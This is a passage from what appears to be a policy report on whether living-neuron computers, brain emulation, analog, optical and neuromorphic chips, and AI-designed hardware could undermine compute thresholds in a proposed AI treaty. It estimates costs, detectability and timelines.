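| Power | 2.4 MW | 9.8 MW |
| New cultures per year | 215,000 | 860,000 |

The lower cost is about a ninth of what Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle cost, and a large buyer would presumably get a discount. So money alone wouldn't stop a government from assembling as many neurons as a person has.

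But it would be nowhere near building a mind. As a brain develops, its neurons form long-range connections and specialised regions. Neurons in a flat culture connect more or less at random, and 107,500 separate cultures could communicate only through their electrodes. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor quoted in Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026), says that even organoids lack the right architecture and compares them to a broom closet in a skyscraper. Copying a real brain's architecture into software is a separate project.

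The electrodes are a severe bottleneck. The chips in the grid experiment had 60 electrodes, or one for every 3,300 neurons. Each step delivered one of three possible readings, which amounts to less than 0.3 bits per second. More electrodes would help, but flat arrays reach only the surface of an organoid. Organoids are also much harder and more expensive to grow than flat cultures, according to *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*.

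Training would be difficult even with better connections. If a culture could take in one word per second continuously, it would receive about 16 million words in six months, roughly a millionth of the text used to train Qwen2.5-7B. People learn to speak from far fewer words than Qwen did, but they have a whole brain and several years. When a culture dies, what it has learned is lost, because nobody knows how to read the strength of every connection between its neurons and recreate it in another culture.

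For the same reason, nobody can load a stolen model into living neurons, whereas neuromorphic and analog chips might be able to run one. A biological computer would have to learn everything from scratch, and no neuron culture has yet learned to do anything that a very small program couldn't.

### Would anyone notice?

Zhou and colleagues say that floating-point measures can't evaluate living neurons, partly because nobody knows exactly how the cells compute. They cite an estimate that a human brain is equivalent to about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Dividing this evenly among 86 billion neurons would give a full CL1 about 9 trillion FLOP/s, or 1% of an H100. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would then allow about 1,700 CL1s. But this calculation assumes that a dish of cells has the same ability per neuron as a working brain, which it clearly doesn't.

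A hybrid system would be easier to assess. The software in the Doom demonstration ran on ordinary hardware, so a regulator could count its operations. If someone attached living neurons to a frontier model, the model would still need the accelerators that governments already watch.

The supply-chain gap is also wide. Biological computers need no high-bandwidth memory, and their electrodes are far too coarse to require EUV lithography. They do have bottlenecks of their own:

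| Input | Suppliers in published experiments | Value as a chokepoint |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cells | Murdoch Children's Research Institute | Low, because cells multiply and laboratories can make new lines |
| Medium and growth proteins | Stemcell Technologies and others | Low, because medical researchers buy the same products |
| Electrode arrays | MaxWell Biosystems, Multi Channel Systems | Moderate, because few laboratories need large numbers of them |
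| Keeping cells alive | CL1 units, or incubators and trained staff | Moderate, because the work is hard to scale up |

An order for 100,000 electrode arrays would probably stand out, but an order for the culture medium might not. A dish in the grid experiment held about a millilitre, so replacing half the medium three times a week in 107,500 units would take about 160 litres a week.

A small installation would be almost impossible to detect from outside. Twenty CL1s draw about 450 watts, less than a single H100, and a laboratory full of them would look like any other biotechnology lab. Even 107,500 units would draw only 2.4 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts that satellites can reliably detect. Inspectors would be more likely to find an installation by tracking purchases and recruitment, since the cells need constant care from people with specialised skills.

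For now, the industry is tiny and seeks publicity. In August 2026 a rack of CL1s began running at the National University of Singapore. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) says the rack has 16 million neurons, the capacity of 20 full units. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives about 200,000 neurons per unit, or 4 million in the rack, and says that another 120 units are running in Melbourne. It adds that no published benchmark supports the claim that the racks save energy. Even if all 140 units were full, they would hold about 0.13% as many neurons as one human brain.

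Biological oversight already covers some of this work, but it protects animals and donors and gives nobody a reason to measure what a finished culture can do. For DishBrain, an animal ethics committee approved the use of mouse embryos, an agreement with the supplier governed the transfer of human stem cells, and the researchers followed Australia's national rules on human research. Customers can also rent neurons through a web browser. Cortical Labs advertises that users of its *Cortical Cloud* need "no lab or device", so the company may be the only party able to notice unusual use.

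Ethical concern might provide an earlier warning than any of these checks. *Playing Brains* examines the moral questions that DishBrain raises, even though DishBrain can barely play Pong. A culture that could hold a conversation or plan an attack would raise much more urgent questions about whether it could suffer, and researchers working openly would face those questions long before a culture became that capable. A secret programme would escape that scrutiny, but it would have to solve the problems of structure, training and survival without help from the rest of the field.

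## Brain emulation

Brain emulation would copy a brain that has already learned, whereas a culture of living neurons has to learn everything from scratch. The copy would probably run on ordinary accelerators, but nobody would have trained it in the usual sense, so a rule about training might not cover it.

Brain emulation has a fairly strict definition. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts a distinction from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). A simulation matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause them, down to some chosen level of detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would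 either remember the event or report that it didn't.

### From a brain to a program

The first step is to scan the brain's structure. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals at or after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The images need a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres because the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are only about 50 nanometres wide. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. An axon one millimetre long can pass through 50,000 images, and an error in any of them can split the traced neuron in two or join it to a neighbour. The finished map of neurons and connections is called a connectome.

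The second step is to turn the connectome into a working model. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares having a scan to knowing the weights of an artificial neural network, and points out that even a perfect scan is useless without a model that can run it. The model needs an equation for each neuron, such as the leaky integrate-and-fire equation that spiking chips use, and a strength for each connection. Electron microscopes don't show strength directly, but researchers can partly infer it from the size of the synapses (the junctions between neurons), since larger ones tend to be stronger, at least in the mouse cortex. They estimate the rest by fitting, which means recording activity in living brains and adjusting the model until its activity matches.

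A 2024 fruit fly brain model by Philip Shiu and colleagues shows that some results need little fitting. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it covers more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses, and every neuron follows the same simple equation. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses times a constant *W*, and is negative if the sending neuron is inhibitory. For example, simultaneous spikes through 10 excitatory and 4 inhibitory synapses give a total input of 10*W* − 4*W*, or 6*W*. The team tuned only *W*, choosing a value at which sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second drove a feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum rate. Of the model's 164 experimental predictions, which were mostly about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct.

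The third step is to run the model and connect it to at least a simulated body or some other way to sense and act, because a brain without input doesn't do much.

### A capable system with no training run

Shiu's team didn't train the fly model to feed or groom. Those abilities came from the fly's wiring, which evolution and development had already shaped. If the same approach worked for a person, the emulation would start with everything that person had learned, and a regulator who counted training operations might find almost none.

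The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²² FLOP. An emulation that needed no training would fall below both thresholds. Inspectors at a monitored data centre would first check whether its chips were training a new AI or running an existing one. An emulation would look like an existing AI being run, even though no developer had trained it.

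Whether the count would be close to zero depends on how much fitting a larger brain needs. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that fitting can take a lot of computing, but they give no estimate because the amount varies so much. For a rough calculation, suppose it takes 10¹⁸ operations to simulate one second of human brain activity, which is Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a spiking model. Fitting that ran the model for 12 days of brain time would use about 10²⁴ operations, and 116 days would use about 10²⁵, the EU threshold. Some newer fitting software also adjusts parameters by backpropagation, as AI developers do. A regulator could reasonably call that training, and the threshold would then work.

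Tracing the neurons would take a lot of computing too. Google used thousands of its TPUs to trace one cubic millimetre of human cortex. A whole human brain imaged at 10 nanometres comes to about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels (three-dimensional pixels). If the software performed 10,000 operations per voxel, an illustrative and probably low figure, tracing would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. About 1,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed would need a year to do that. This work is inference by an image-analysis model, so it wouldn't count towards a training threshold, but anyone tracking chips could see the cluster.

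Some "digital brains" need an ordinary training run. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. A training-compute threshold could apply to such a model as it would to any other AI model.

### From the worm to the human cortex

Researchers have complete connectomes only for very small animals:

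| Animal | Neurons | Structure mapped so far | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Whole nervous system, first in 1986 | Basic movement |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Feeding, grooming, parts of vision |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with proofreading under way in 2025 | Eye movements and swimming reflexes |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, or 0.2% of the brain | Small regions of cortex |
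| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, or less than a millionth of the brain | Human-sized networks with estimated wiring |

The first complete map of an adult fly brain took 33 person-years of proofreading. In September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus published a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map to date.

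The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a living mouse and then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but by January 2025 people had checked the axons of only about 1,700 neurons. The largest human sample, which came from an epilepsy operation, contains about 16,000 neurons, and its first release included only 104 that experts had fully corrected.

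The boldest claim of 2026 concerned the fly. In March, the American start-up Eon Systems showed a virtual fly whose movements depended on a model of a real fly's brain. The headline of The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* treated this as a claim, while Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* called it an upload and put the underlying model's accuracy at 95%. That model was Shiu's, for which Zanichelli and colleagues give 91%. (Shiu is one of those colleagues and also worked on Eon's fly.)

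Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The virtual fly follows taste cues to food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust collects on them, and then eats. The brain model and the body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. But the brain model mostly selects which movement to make and how fast to go or turn, while separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. Eon's team also set by hand how strongly the brain's signals affect the body, and used only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry such signals in a real fly. The visual system was active but hardly influenced the fly's behavior. The model has no hormones or hunger and can't learn.

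Eon Systems cautions that the result doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. The result does support the narrower conclusion that the wiring contains enough information to reproduce some reflexes. Some of what the model lacks may lie outside the brain. A map published in June 2026, covered in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, suggests that much of the control of the fly's body comes from local circuits.

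### What a scan would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, each scanning with 91 beams at once and averaging 200 million voxels per second, could image a mouse brain in about four years. The table extends the calculation to a human brain, using the same report's prices of $0.5 million to $10 million per microscope and $1,000 to $5,000 per hour of use.

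| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels at 10 nm | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Raw data | About 1 exabyte | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes |
| Microscopes for a four-year scan | 20 | 48,000 |
| Buying the microscopes | $10 million to $200 million | $24 billion to $480 billion |
| Imaging at hourly rates | $0.7 billion to $3.5 billion | $1.7 trillion to $8.3 trillion |

The hourly rates probably include some of the purchase price, so the last two rows shouldn't be added together. The mouse figures may also be optimistic. Elsewhere in the report, Zanichelli and colleagues extrapolate from a project already under way and estimate that the imaging would take 40 to 50 microscopes five years.

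Proofreading could add more than $1 billion for a mouse brain at current prices, because a person needs about 40 hours to correct just the local branches of one large cortical neuron. This is the cost most likely to fall quickly. The PATHFINDER system reportedly made proofreading 84 times as productive on high-quality images, and other researchers are trying to give each neuron a molecular barcode so that software can match its fragments.

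The total cost per neuron has dropped from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, nearly 250 times as much as Amazon's $35 billion data centre in New Carlisle. A mouse brain would cost $7 billion, which a large company or a government could afford if it considered the work important enough.

### Running a human brain

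*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the most careful estimate of the computing involved. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about one H100, is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, and he considers anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. But these figures are for software that performs tasks as well as a brain, which wouldn't have to copy any particular brain's workings.

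Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power brain emulation would need. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces their figures: 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to emulate a network of spiking neurons, 10²² to emulate the electrical behaviour of each cell, and 10²⁵ to emulate its chemistry. The last column of the table shows what each estimate would mean for someone who stayed within the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, assuming the chips ran at full speed.

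| Estimate | FLOP/s | H100-equivalents | Time for 16 H100s to run one second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹³ | 0.01 | 0.0006 seconds |
| Carlsmith, central | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 0.06 seconds |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁷ | 100 | 6 seconds |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 1 minute |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical | 10²² | 10 million | 1 week |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemical | 10²⁵ | 10 billion | 20 years |

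On Carlsmith's central estimate, the limit would allow 16 brain-equivalents at normal speed. On the spiking estimate, it would allow one brain running very slowly, and on the other two estimates it would rule out anything useful.

These figures leave out memory, which may be the tighter limit. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. That is a tenth of an H100's speed but the memory of 13 to 25 H100s. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. At one byte each, they would fill 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. If there are 10¹⁵ synapses and each needs four bytes, they would fill the memory of 50,000 H100s.

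Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory between them, little more than 1% of the 100 terabytes needed. The owner could keep the rest in ordinary server memory, but each H100 can fetch only about 64 gigabytes per second from there, so all sixteen together would take about 100 seconds to read everything once. The computer has to read a synapse each time the neuron before it fires. If neurons fire once a second on average, the emulation would run about 100 times slower than a brain, and emulating an hour of brain activity would take about four days.

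This protection comes from the way H100s are built. A custom machine with 100 terabytes of fast memory and only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of arithmetic would count as a single H100-equivalent. The dense analog memory that engineers hope to build for language models might suit such a machine well. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* argues that running a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 100 graphics cards because of their memory speed, and most of their arithmetic capacity would sit idle. The commenter accepts that the brain probably stores much less than 10¹⁴ bytes of real information, but argues that compressing the model would make it slower to run.

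The largest attempt so far also suggests that raw processing speed isn't the main problem. A team led by Lu simulated a network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 GPUs, and it ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. The team estimated the wiring from the kind of brain scans hospitals use, which can't show individual neurons, so the simulation tested scale and didn't reproduce any particular person's mind. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for such simulations.

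If 1,250 H100s were enough for brain emulation, they would draw about 1.6 megawatts, including their share of the data centre's other equipment. A satellite search would probably miss them, though such a large purchase of chips could be hard to hide.

### Would an emulation be dangerous?

An emulation of one person running at normal speed would be about as dangerous as that person with a good internet connection. The greater worry is that its owner could speed it up or copy it. A government that scanned one expert in biological weapons could run hundreds of copies.

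For now, one large data centre could hold hundreds of emulated human brains. The New Carlisle data centre, with 700,000 H100-equivalents, would hold about 560 at 1,250 H100s each. Hiring 560 experts would cost far less than $35 billion. Copies that never formed new memories would need less hardware, because they could all share one set of weights, as the users of a language model do. Copies that learned would become different from one another, so each would need its own 100 terabytes.

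Speed is harder to predict. An H100 can read its whole memory about 40 times a second, so 1,250 of them could in theory run a brain at 40 times normal speed if its neurons fired once a second. Lu's simulation ran at least 65 times slower than normal speed, and engineers would have to close that gap before they could run a brain faster than normal.

Some people hope emulations would be safer than other AI because they would share human values. That depends on whom the owner scans and how accurate the copy is. A slightly inaccurate emulation might not have the original's character, and an owner could pressure copies in ways no employer could. If an emulation can suffer, running one could be a serious wrong in itself.

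Critics doubt that any of this will work from a scan alone. Their best example is the worm, whose wiring researchers have had for 40 years. Models of its roughly 300 neurons still reproduce only basic behaviour. A connectome leaves out most of the chemistry that changes how neurons respond, and very different settings of a model can produce the same activity. With a worm or a fish, researchers can record much of the living brain to narrow down the settings. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to do that for a whole mouse brain, let alone a human one. They hope instead to learn from small animals how structure determines function, then apply those rules to larger brains. Nobody has shown that this works across a whole mammalian brain.

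The research could matter even if it never produces a human emulation. It might reveal how brains learn so much from so little data, and developers could then build that method into ordinary AI. Carlsmith's central estimate is that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which adds up to 9.5 × 10²³ operations over the first 30 years of life (about 950 million seconds). An AI that learned as efficiently could reach adult ability with less than a tenth of the compute in the EU threshold, and just under the level banned by the draft treaty. It would count as a trained model, but a small one. This calculation leaves out whatever evolution has already built into a newborn's brain, which may be a great deal. Forty years of studying the worm's connectome also hasn't produced the methods behind today's leading models. Still, this route needs only a useful discovery about how a mouse or fish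 brain learns, so it could become dangerous long before anyone could afford to scan a human brain.

### Microscopes as a chokepoint

An organisation that wanted to emulate a person would need to scan a brain, which AI developers don't have to do. Zanichelli and colleagues report that only a handful of facilities worldwide have several high-speed electron microscopes. They estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if neighbouring fields are included. A human scan would need buildings the size of chip factories. Even if compression shrank the data 128-fold, as it has for smaller scans, the project would have to store about 20 exabytes. Governments could watch for a project of that size without restricting connectomics research.

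Expansion microscopy, a newer method, uses equipment that is easier to get. Researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show its synapses. One team used a standard microscope to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. At that rate, about 90 such microscopes running continuously could image a whole mouse brain in four years. Biology departments and hospitals worldwide own similar microscopes, so an order for 90 might attract little attention. Imaging a human brain in the same time would still take more than 200,000 of them.

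Any control on scanning would also have to work before the first successful emulation of a human brain, because anyone who stole a copy of the finished model would not need microscopes or neuroscientists. The raw images of a human brain would fill a large part of the world's data storage, but the model might take up only 100 terabytes, which fits on a few dozen ordinary hard disks.

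## How soon could another kind of hardware catch up?

A regulator who sees a new kind of computer coming may be able to change the rules before it matters. How much warning the regulator gets depends on how quickly the hardware passes through four stages. First, a laboratory device shows that the physics works. Second, an inference product runs trained models well enough that customers pay for it. Third, the hardware trains a model at frontier scale, comparable to the best of its day. Fourth, factories can make many thousands of reliable units a year.

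| Hardware | Most advanced evidence | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and TPUs | Have trained frontier models for years | All four |
| Digital neuromorphic chips | A NorthPole rack ran an 8-billion-weight model in 2025 | Advanced prototype for inference |
| Analog in-memory chips | A 14-nanometre chip ran a small transformer in 2025 | Laboratory device for language models |
| Optical processors | Lightmatter's processor ran an early language model in 2025 | Laboratory device for language models, perhaps a product for other tasks |
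| Living neurons | A rack of CL1s began running in Singapore in August 2026 | Laboratory device, although customers can buy one |
| Brain emulation | A model of a fly's brain steered a virtual body in March 2026 | Laboratory demonstration on ordinary chips |

Optical computing's timeline is the hardest to estimate. Stan (2026), in *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs*, reports that Lightelligence claims to be the first company to deploy hybrid optical-electronic computing on a large scale. But the company's published results for its PACE system concern Ising problems, not language models. According to Jiang (2026), in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*, the director of a new optical computing laboratory in Shanghai says that fundamental scientific challenges keep optical chips from reaching their theoretical performance.

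Brain emulation needs no new chips, so its timetable depends on progress in microscopes and neuroscience. A secret project could also do without mass production, since 30 to 60 wafers of NorthPole chips could hold a model with 500 billion weights.

### The hardware lottery

AI methods and AI chips have developed together, which makes it hard for a different kind of chip to compete. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Researchers mostly pursue ideas that run well on the machines they have. Chipmakers then design their next machines for those ideas, which makes trying anything else more expensive. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives the example of transformers, which suit today's accelerators so well that developers may neglect text diffusion,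 a method that refines a whole passage at once.

The SpikingBrain team simplified its model's neurons to suit GPUs, which made the model less like the networks that spiking chips were designed to run.

The lottery also makes it hard to judge the alternatives fairly. Local learning rules have produced no good language model, but nobody has spent billions of dollars trying to build one with them. Some of the poor results in neuromorphic and biological computing may reflect neglect, in which case progress could speed up if a few large organisations took an interest.

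GPUs keep getting better. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, put the output per megawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system at 5.4 times that of the previous generation, the GB200. They compared results from July 2026 with those from 2025, when the GB200 was at a similar stage of development. If a start-up had set out to build an optical processor ten times as efficient as a GB200, its advantage over Vera Rubin would now be less than twofold. It would also have to persuade customers to rewrite their software.

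### How earlier chips fared

GPUs are the best example of a fast transition. In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers use GPUs for general calculations. In 2012, researchers in Toronto used two gaming GPUs to train AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and other researchers soon stopped training such networks on ordinary processors. The change took only about five years because Nvidia was already mass-producing GPUs for video games.

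Something similar could happen again with a product that factories already make for another purpose. One candidate is flash memory, which analog computers might use in a modified form. Another is optical connections for data centres, because a large industry making them would also learn to make optical chips cheaply and with few faults.

Google developed its TPU more deliberately. The first version, which Google began using in its data centres in 2015, could only run trained models. A version that could also train them followed in 2017. So one of the world's richest technology companies needed about two years to add training, even with a digital chip that an ordinary foundry could make. Others have taken longer. Shan and colleagues say that Meta's and Microsoft's custom AI chip programmes started well before OpenAI's but have yet to succeed.

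Analog and optical computers have a longer record of disappointment. Intel announced an analog neural-network chip with about 10,000 weights in 1989, and AT&T's Bell Labs demonstrated an optical processor in 1990, but neither displaced digital chips. The American start-up Mythic developed analog in-memory chips for inference but ran out of money in 2022, although investors later revived it. Lightmatter has moved its main business from optical computing to optical connections. This record is a good reason to be skeptical of the launch dates companies announce, though it doesn't prove that the underlying physics can't work.

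Hardware that depends on a new material takes longer still. *Materials Informatics* (2026) puts the historical time from laboratory to market at 10 to 30 years. It credits the Materials Genome Initiative, a US programme begun in 2011, with shortening the process from over two decades to under ten years. According to *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), gallium nitride and silicon carbide, two materials for power electronics, took about twenty years to get from the first devices to a foundry design kit. Such a kit contains the rules and component models that let outside engineers order chips from a factory. The same paper sets out milestones for transistors made from sheets a few atoms thick. It says that if researchers have reached none of them by the 2030s, the obstacles are probably more fundamental than they now appear.

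### AI as a chip designer

All of these dates come from a time when people did nearly all the research. AI systems now do much of the research at leading AI companies, and in 2026 they solved major open problems in mathematics and algorithms. If they can do the same for hardware, forecasts based on these dates will overestimate how long another kind of hardware would take to catch up.

AI agents can already design digital chips. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent from the company Verkor that produced the complete layout of a simple processor from a 219-word description in 12 hours. The processor performed about as well as one from a cheap 2011 laptop. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported that a new version of the agent could handle tasks 80 times larger. In 80 hours, it designed an accelerator for attention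 from a description of a compression method that Google had announced only weeks earlier. Verkor mapped the design onto a programmable chip instead of manufacturing it, and tested it in simulation with very short texts.

For comparison, Krishna and colleagues estimate that a new chip usually costs over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. Their accelerator is much smaller than a data-centre chip, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But their work suggests that a small group may soon be able to do design work that used to take a large company. That would weaken one check on unusual hardware, a regulator's ability to watch the few teams able to design it.

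AI agents have also started working on less familiar designs. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports on Frostbite, a processor with 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core, or 3.83 times on the 15 test programs that AI had not tuned. These results also come from tests before manufacture, and Frostbite is a general-purpose processor, not an AI accelerator.

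Optical devices suit this approach because software can simulate how light moves through them. Kharel, Khavasi and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous agentic design for photonics*, gave general-purpose coding agents a simulator, a goal and a set of manufacturing rules. An agent proposed a shape, simulated it, kept or rejected the change, and tried again. For a tight bend in a light channel, it reduced the simulated loss from 10% to 2.5% within 50 attempts. After ten such bends in a row, 78% of the light would remain instead of 35%. On another task, an agent routed 32 electrical connections in under two and a half minutes, compared with two to three hours for a person.

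Kharel and colleagues work for Flexcompute, which sells the simulation software. An engineer had to correct two mistakes before the agent could start on the most complicated design. The team didn't build any of the devices, and *VortexChat* (2026), which describes another AI system for designing optical chips, says that feedback from physical devices is still underdeveloped in this field.

### Jalapeño and the time that remains

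The best evidence from a real product is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip. It is a conventional digital accelerator for inference, made by TSMC. OpenAI (2026) says its own models helped take the chip from initial design to tape-out (when the finished design goes to the factory) in nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months because they start from the team's first hires. The table uses Shan and colleagues' dates, except for the first deployment date, which is OpenAI's plan.

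| Step | Date | Months since hiring began |
|---|---|---|
| First hiring | Mid-2024 | 0 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 | 16 |
| First chips in the laboratory | About May 2026 | 22 |
| First deployment | End of 2026 | 29 |
| Most of the first production | End of 2027 | 41 |

Even if AI had eliminated the first 16 of the 41 months, 25 would have remained. Jalapeño also had the advantages of an experienced partner in Broadcom, a working factory and a rich customer. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the chip isn't designed for training, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia.

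AI can shorten some of the work after tape-out, especially writing software. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI helped engineers get three models outside the original plan running well on the chip within two months. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written code was 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Shan and colleagues think this could end Nvidia's advantage from CUDA. It would also remove part of the hardware lottery, because writing good software for a new chip would no longer take years. But Jalapeño does the same matrix arithmetic as a GPU. A spiking or analog chip may need a different model or training method, and AI would have to discover that as well as write the code.

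Manufacturing has changed less. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) reports that Nvidia and its partners made calculations for masks, the patterned plates used in lithography, 40 to 60 times faster. But faster calculations don't shorten wafer processing, which the chip industry said in 2021 took about 12 weeks on average, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. In selected factory uses, AI has raised equipment output by about 3% to 5%. Some individual steps are improving faster. Kong (2026), in *China team cuts 3D optical chip production time from hours to seconds*, describes a method that runs parts of the job in parallel. A factory would still have to show that thousands of those chips work reliably.

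A computer can check a proof or time an algorithm almost at once, but engineers have to wait for a chip to be made before they can test it. Suppose a new kind of analog chip needs five rounds of design and testing, and each round takes nine months to design, six to manufacture and three to test, as Jalapeño's first round did. The project would take 90 months. If AI cut each design stage to one week, the project would still take about 46 months. A well-funded team could save more time by testing several designs at once, or by using better simulations to reduce the number of rounds.

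Some technologies are easier to simulate well than others. OpenAI's simulator predicted Jalapeño's performance to within 5%. Kharel and colleagues say that simulations of optical devices often leave out variations introduced by manufacturing, so engineers have to go through several tape-outs. Analog memory cells vary and drift in similar ways. A culture of living neurons takes about three months to grow, so ten experiments that each depended on the last would take about two and a half years, no matter how capable the AI planning them was.

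AI could save the most time on new materials, because much of the traditional delay comes from choosing the wrong one. *Born-Qualified* (2026) describes a hypothetical team that spends years finding a record-breaking semiconductor, discovers that factories can't make it well, and needs five more years to bring it to market. An AI system that considered manufacturing from the start might choose a less impressive material and have packaged prototypes within 18 months, without any factory machine running faster.

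### What export controls have encouraged

A rule that makes GPUs scarce also increases the reward for replacing them. China is the best place to look for this effect because the United States has restricted its access to AI chips since 2022. The optical laboratory in Shanghai opened in June 2026 as a joint venture between Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Lightelligence. Jiang and Stan both present it as a way around American controls, though in the remarks Jiang quotes, the laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, spoke of bandwidth, delay and energy efficiency. Lightelligence's shares rose about 380% on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in April, so investors expect demand for optical hardware. Some of that demand would exist without the controls, because data centres everywhere are short of electricity.

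Most of the Chinese response has been more conventional. *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (Cao, 2026) describes a debate over whether Chinese firms should copy the general-purpose GPU or build custom digital chips for a narrower range of tasks. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates how many times more computing capacity the United States will have than Chinese firms in two scenarios, one in which Washington lets Chinese firms rent American capacity and one in which it strictly enforces the controls.

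| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows rental | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Under strict enforcement, the 2030 result depends mainly on how quickly Chinese factories can expand production of ordinary chips. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, has argued that tighter controls would only make China self-reliant sooner. The forecast doesn't rely on optical, analog or neuromorphic hardware, and a government planning for 2030 probably wouldn't rely on it either.

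A worldwide halt would create different incentives from export controls. Export controls leave China free to make conventional accelerators, so most of the money goes into those. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would put conventional accelerators under inspection everywhere, including those made in China. Anyone who still wanted to build a forbidden model would have more reason to try unconventional hardware, but would lose the open market, public investors and published research that help hardware companies now. China's experience therefore shows that restrictions redirect effort towards substitutes, but not how much effort would go into a secret one.

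### A pause of years and a monopoly of decades

Developers are unlikely to undermine a pause of three to five years by training a frontier model on unconventional hardware. Wu and colleagues' largest simulated analog training run used about five million times less compute than the EU threshold, and nobody has published a better result on a physical analog chip. Even a conventional chip with OpenAI's money behind it takes over three years to reach large-scale production.

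Inference hardware could change within that time. NorthPole already runs small language models, and an ordinary 12-nanometre factory can make it. A similar chip with more memory would need a new design but no new physics, and if it followed Jalapeño's timetable after tape-out, it could be in volume production in a little over two years. Anyone planning a five-year pause should therefore take neuromorphic inference chips seriously, at least if they worry about stolen models.

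The arguments for slow change are much weaker over several decades. GPUs now outcompete other hardware because anyone can buy better ones each year. Under the draft treaty, a rival machine would only have to outperform the 16 H100s allowed outside monitored facilities, or a hidden stock of smuggled ones. That target would stay fixed while the rival improved.

A halt also would not stop engineers from using AI to design hardware. The draft treaty would preserve access to current AI applications, and Design Conductor 2.0 runs on models released by April 2026. Even if AI never improved, engineers could keep using it to develop hardware for fifty years.

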